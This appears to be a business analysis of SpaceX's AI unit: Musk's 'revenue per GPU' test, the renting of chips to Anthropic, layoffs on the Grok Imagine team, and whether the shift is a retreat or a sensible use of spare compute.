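On November 23, the New York Times reported that Musk had told staff the company was falling behind in AI. He had begun to judge projects by their "revenue per GPU," the income from each chip they used. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete." Udinmwen reported Musk's warning that wasting chips was a firing offense.

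This test is demanding because the chips rent for so much. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip. A product that uses 10,000 chips would therefore have to bring in $38 million a month to match what SpaceX could get by renting them out.

Grok Imagine, the tool for making images and videos, was hit hardest. SpaceX laid off around 60 people, most of the team, in about a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The company moved other engineers to the main Grok model. Musk had said in October that Grok Bot would use Midjourney, so SpaceX already had another company's image tool to fall back on.

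Taken literally, the test would also have stopped work on Grok. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reported that training Grok 4.5 used tens of thousands of chips. Renting out 30,000 chips for two months at Anthropic's rate would earn about $230 million, while a model in training earns nothing. Musk added engineers to the main model, so he evidently doesn't apply the test to it in the same way.

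### Retreat, or a good use of spare chips?

This can all be read as a retreat. The chat's name sounds like an admission of defeat, and the rentals directly help competitors. Anthropic was short of chips, and SpaceX rented it chips to serve more Claude Code users and train the next Claude. The contract runs for years, so Colossus 1 may not be available for Grok even if the AI unit finds a good use for it. Managers who have to justify every chip could also drop research that might produce results in two years and rent the chips to Anthropic now.

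The other reading is that SpaceX had more chips than its researchers could use well. Idle chips lose value every month as newer ones appear. SpaceX can spend Anthropic's rent on the good data and experienced people that Grok's coding effort seems to have lacked. If SpaceX had refused, Anthropic would probably have found at least some of the capacity elsewhere.

SpaceX's spending fits this second reading better. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the AI segment accounted for $15.83 billion of the company's capital expenditure in the second quarter, six times the segment's revenue. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI capacity in August and planned to have 10 by the end of 2027. A company that only wanted to rent out computing capacity could build all that, but it wouldn't also train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and pay $60 billion for a code editor. Musk may have meant his message to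 the engineers to provoke them, as he probably did with his remark to Cursor's staff about not being used to losing.

So SpaceX has narrowed its ambitions in AI without giving up on Grok. It dropped a side product and kept the model that matters for coding. The share of its chips that go to training Grok would test this, but SpaceX doesn't publish it. If that share fell through the autumn while the rentals grew, Grok 4.8's delay would look more like a choice than the result of a software rewrite.
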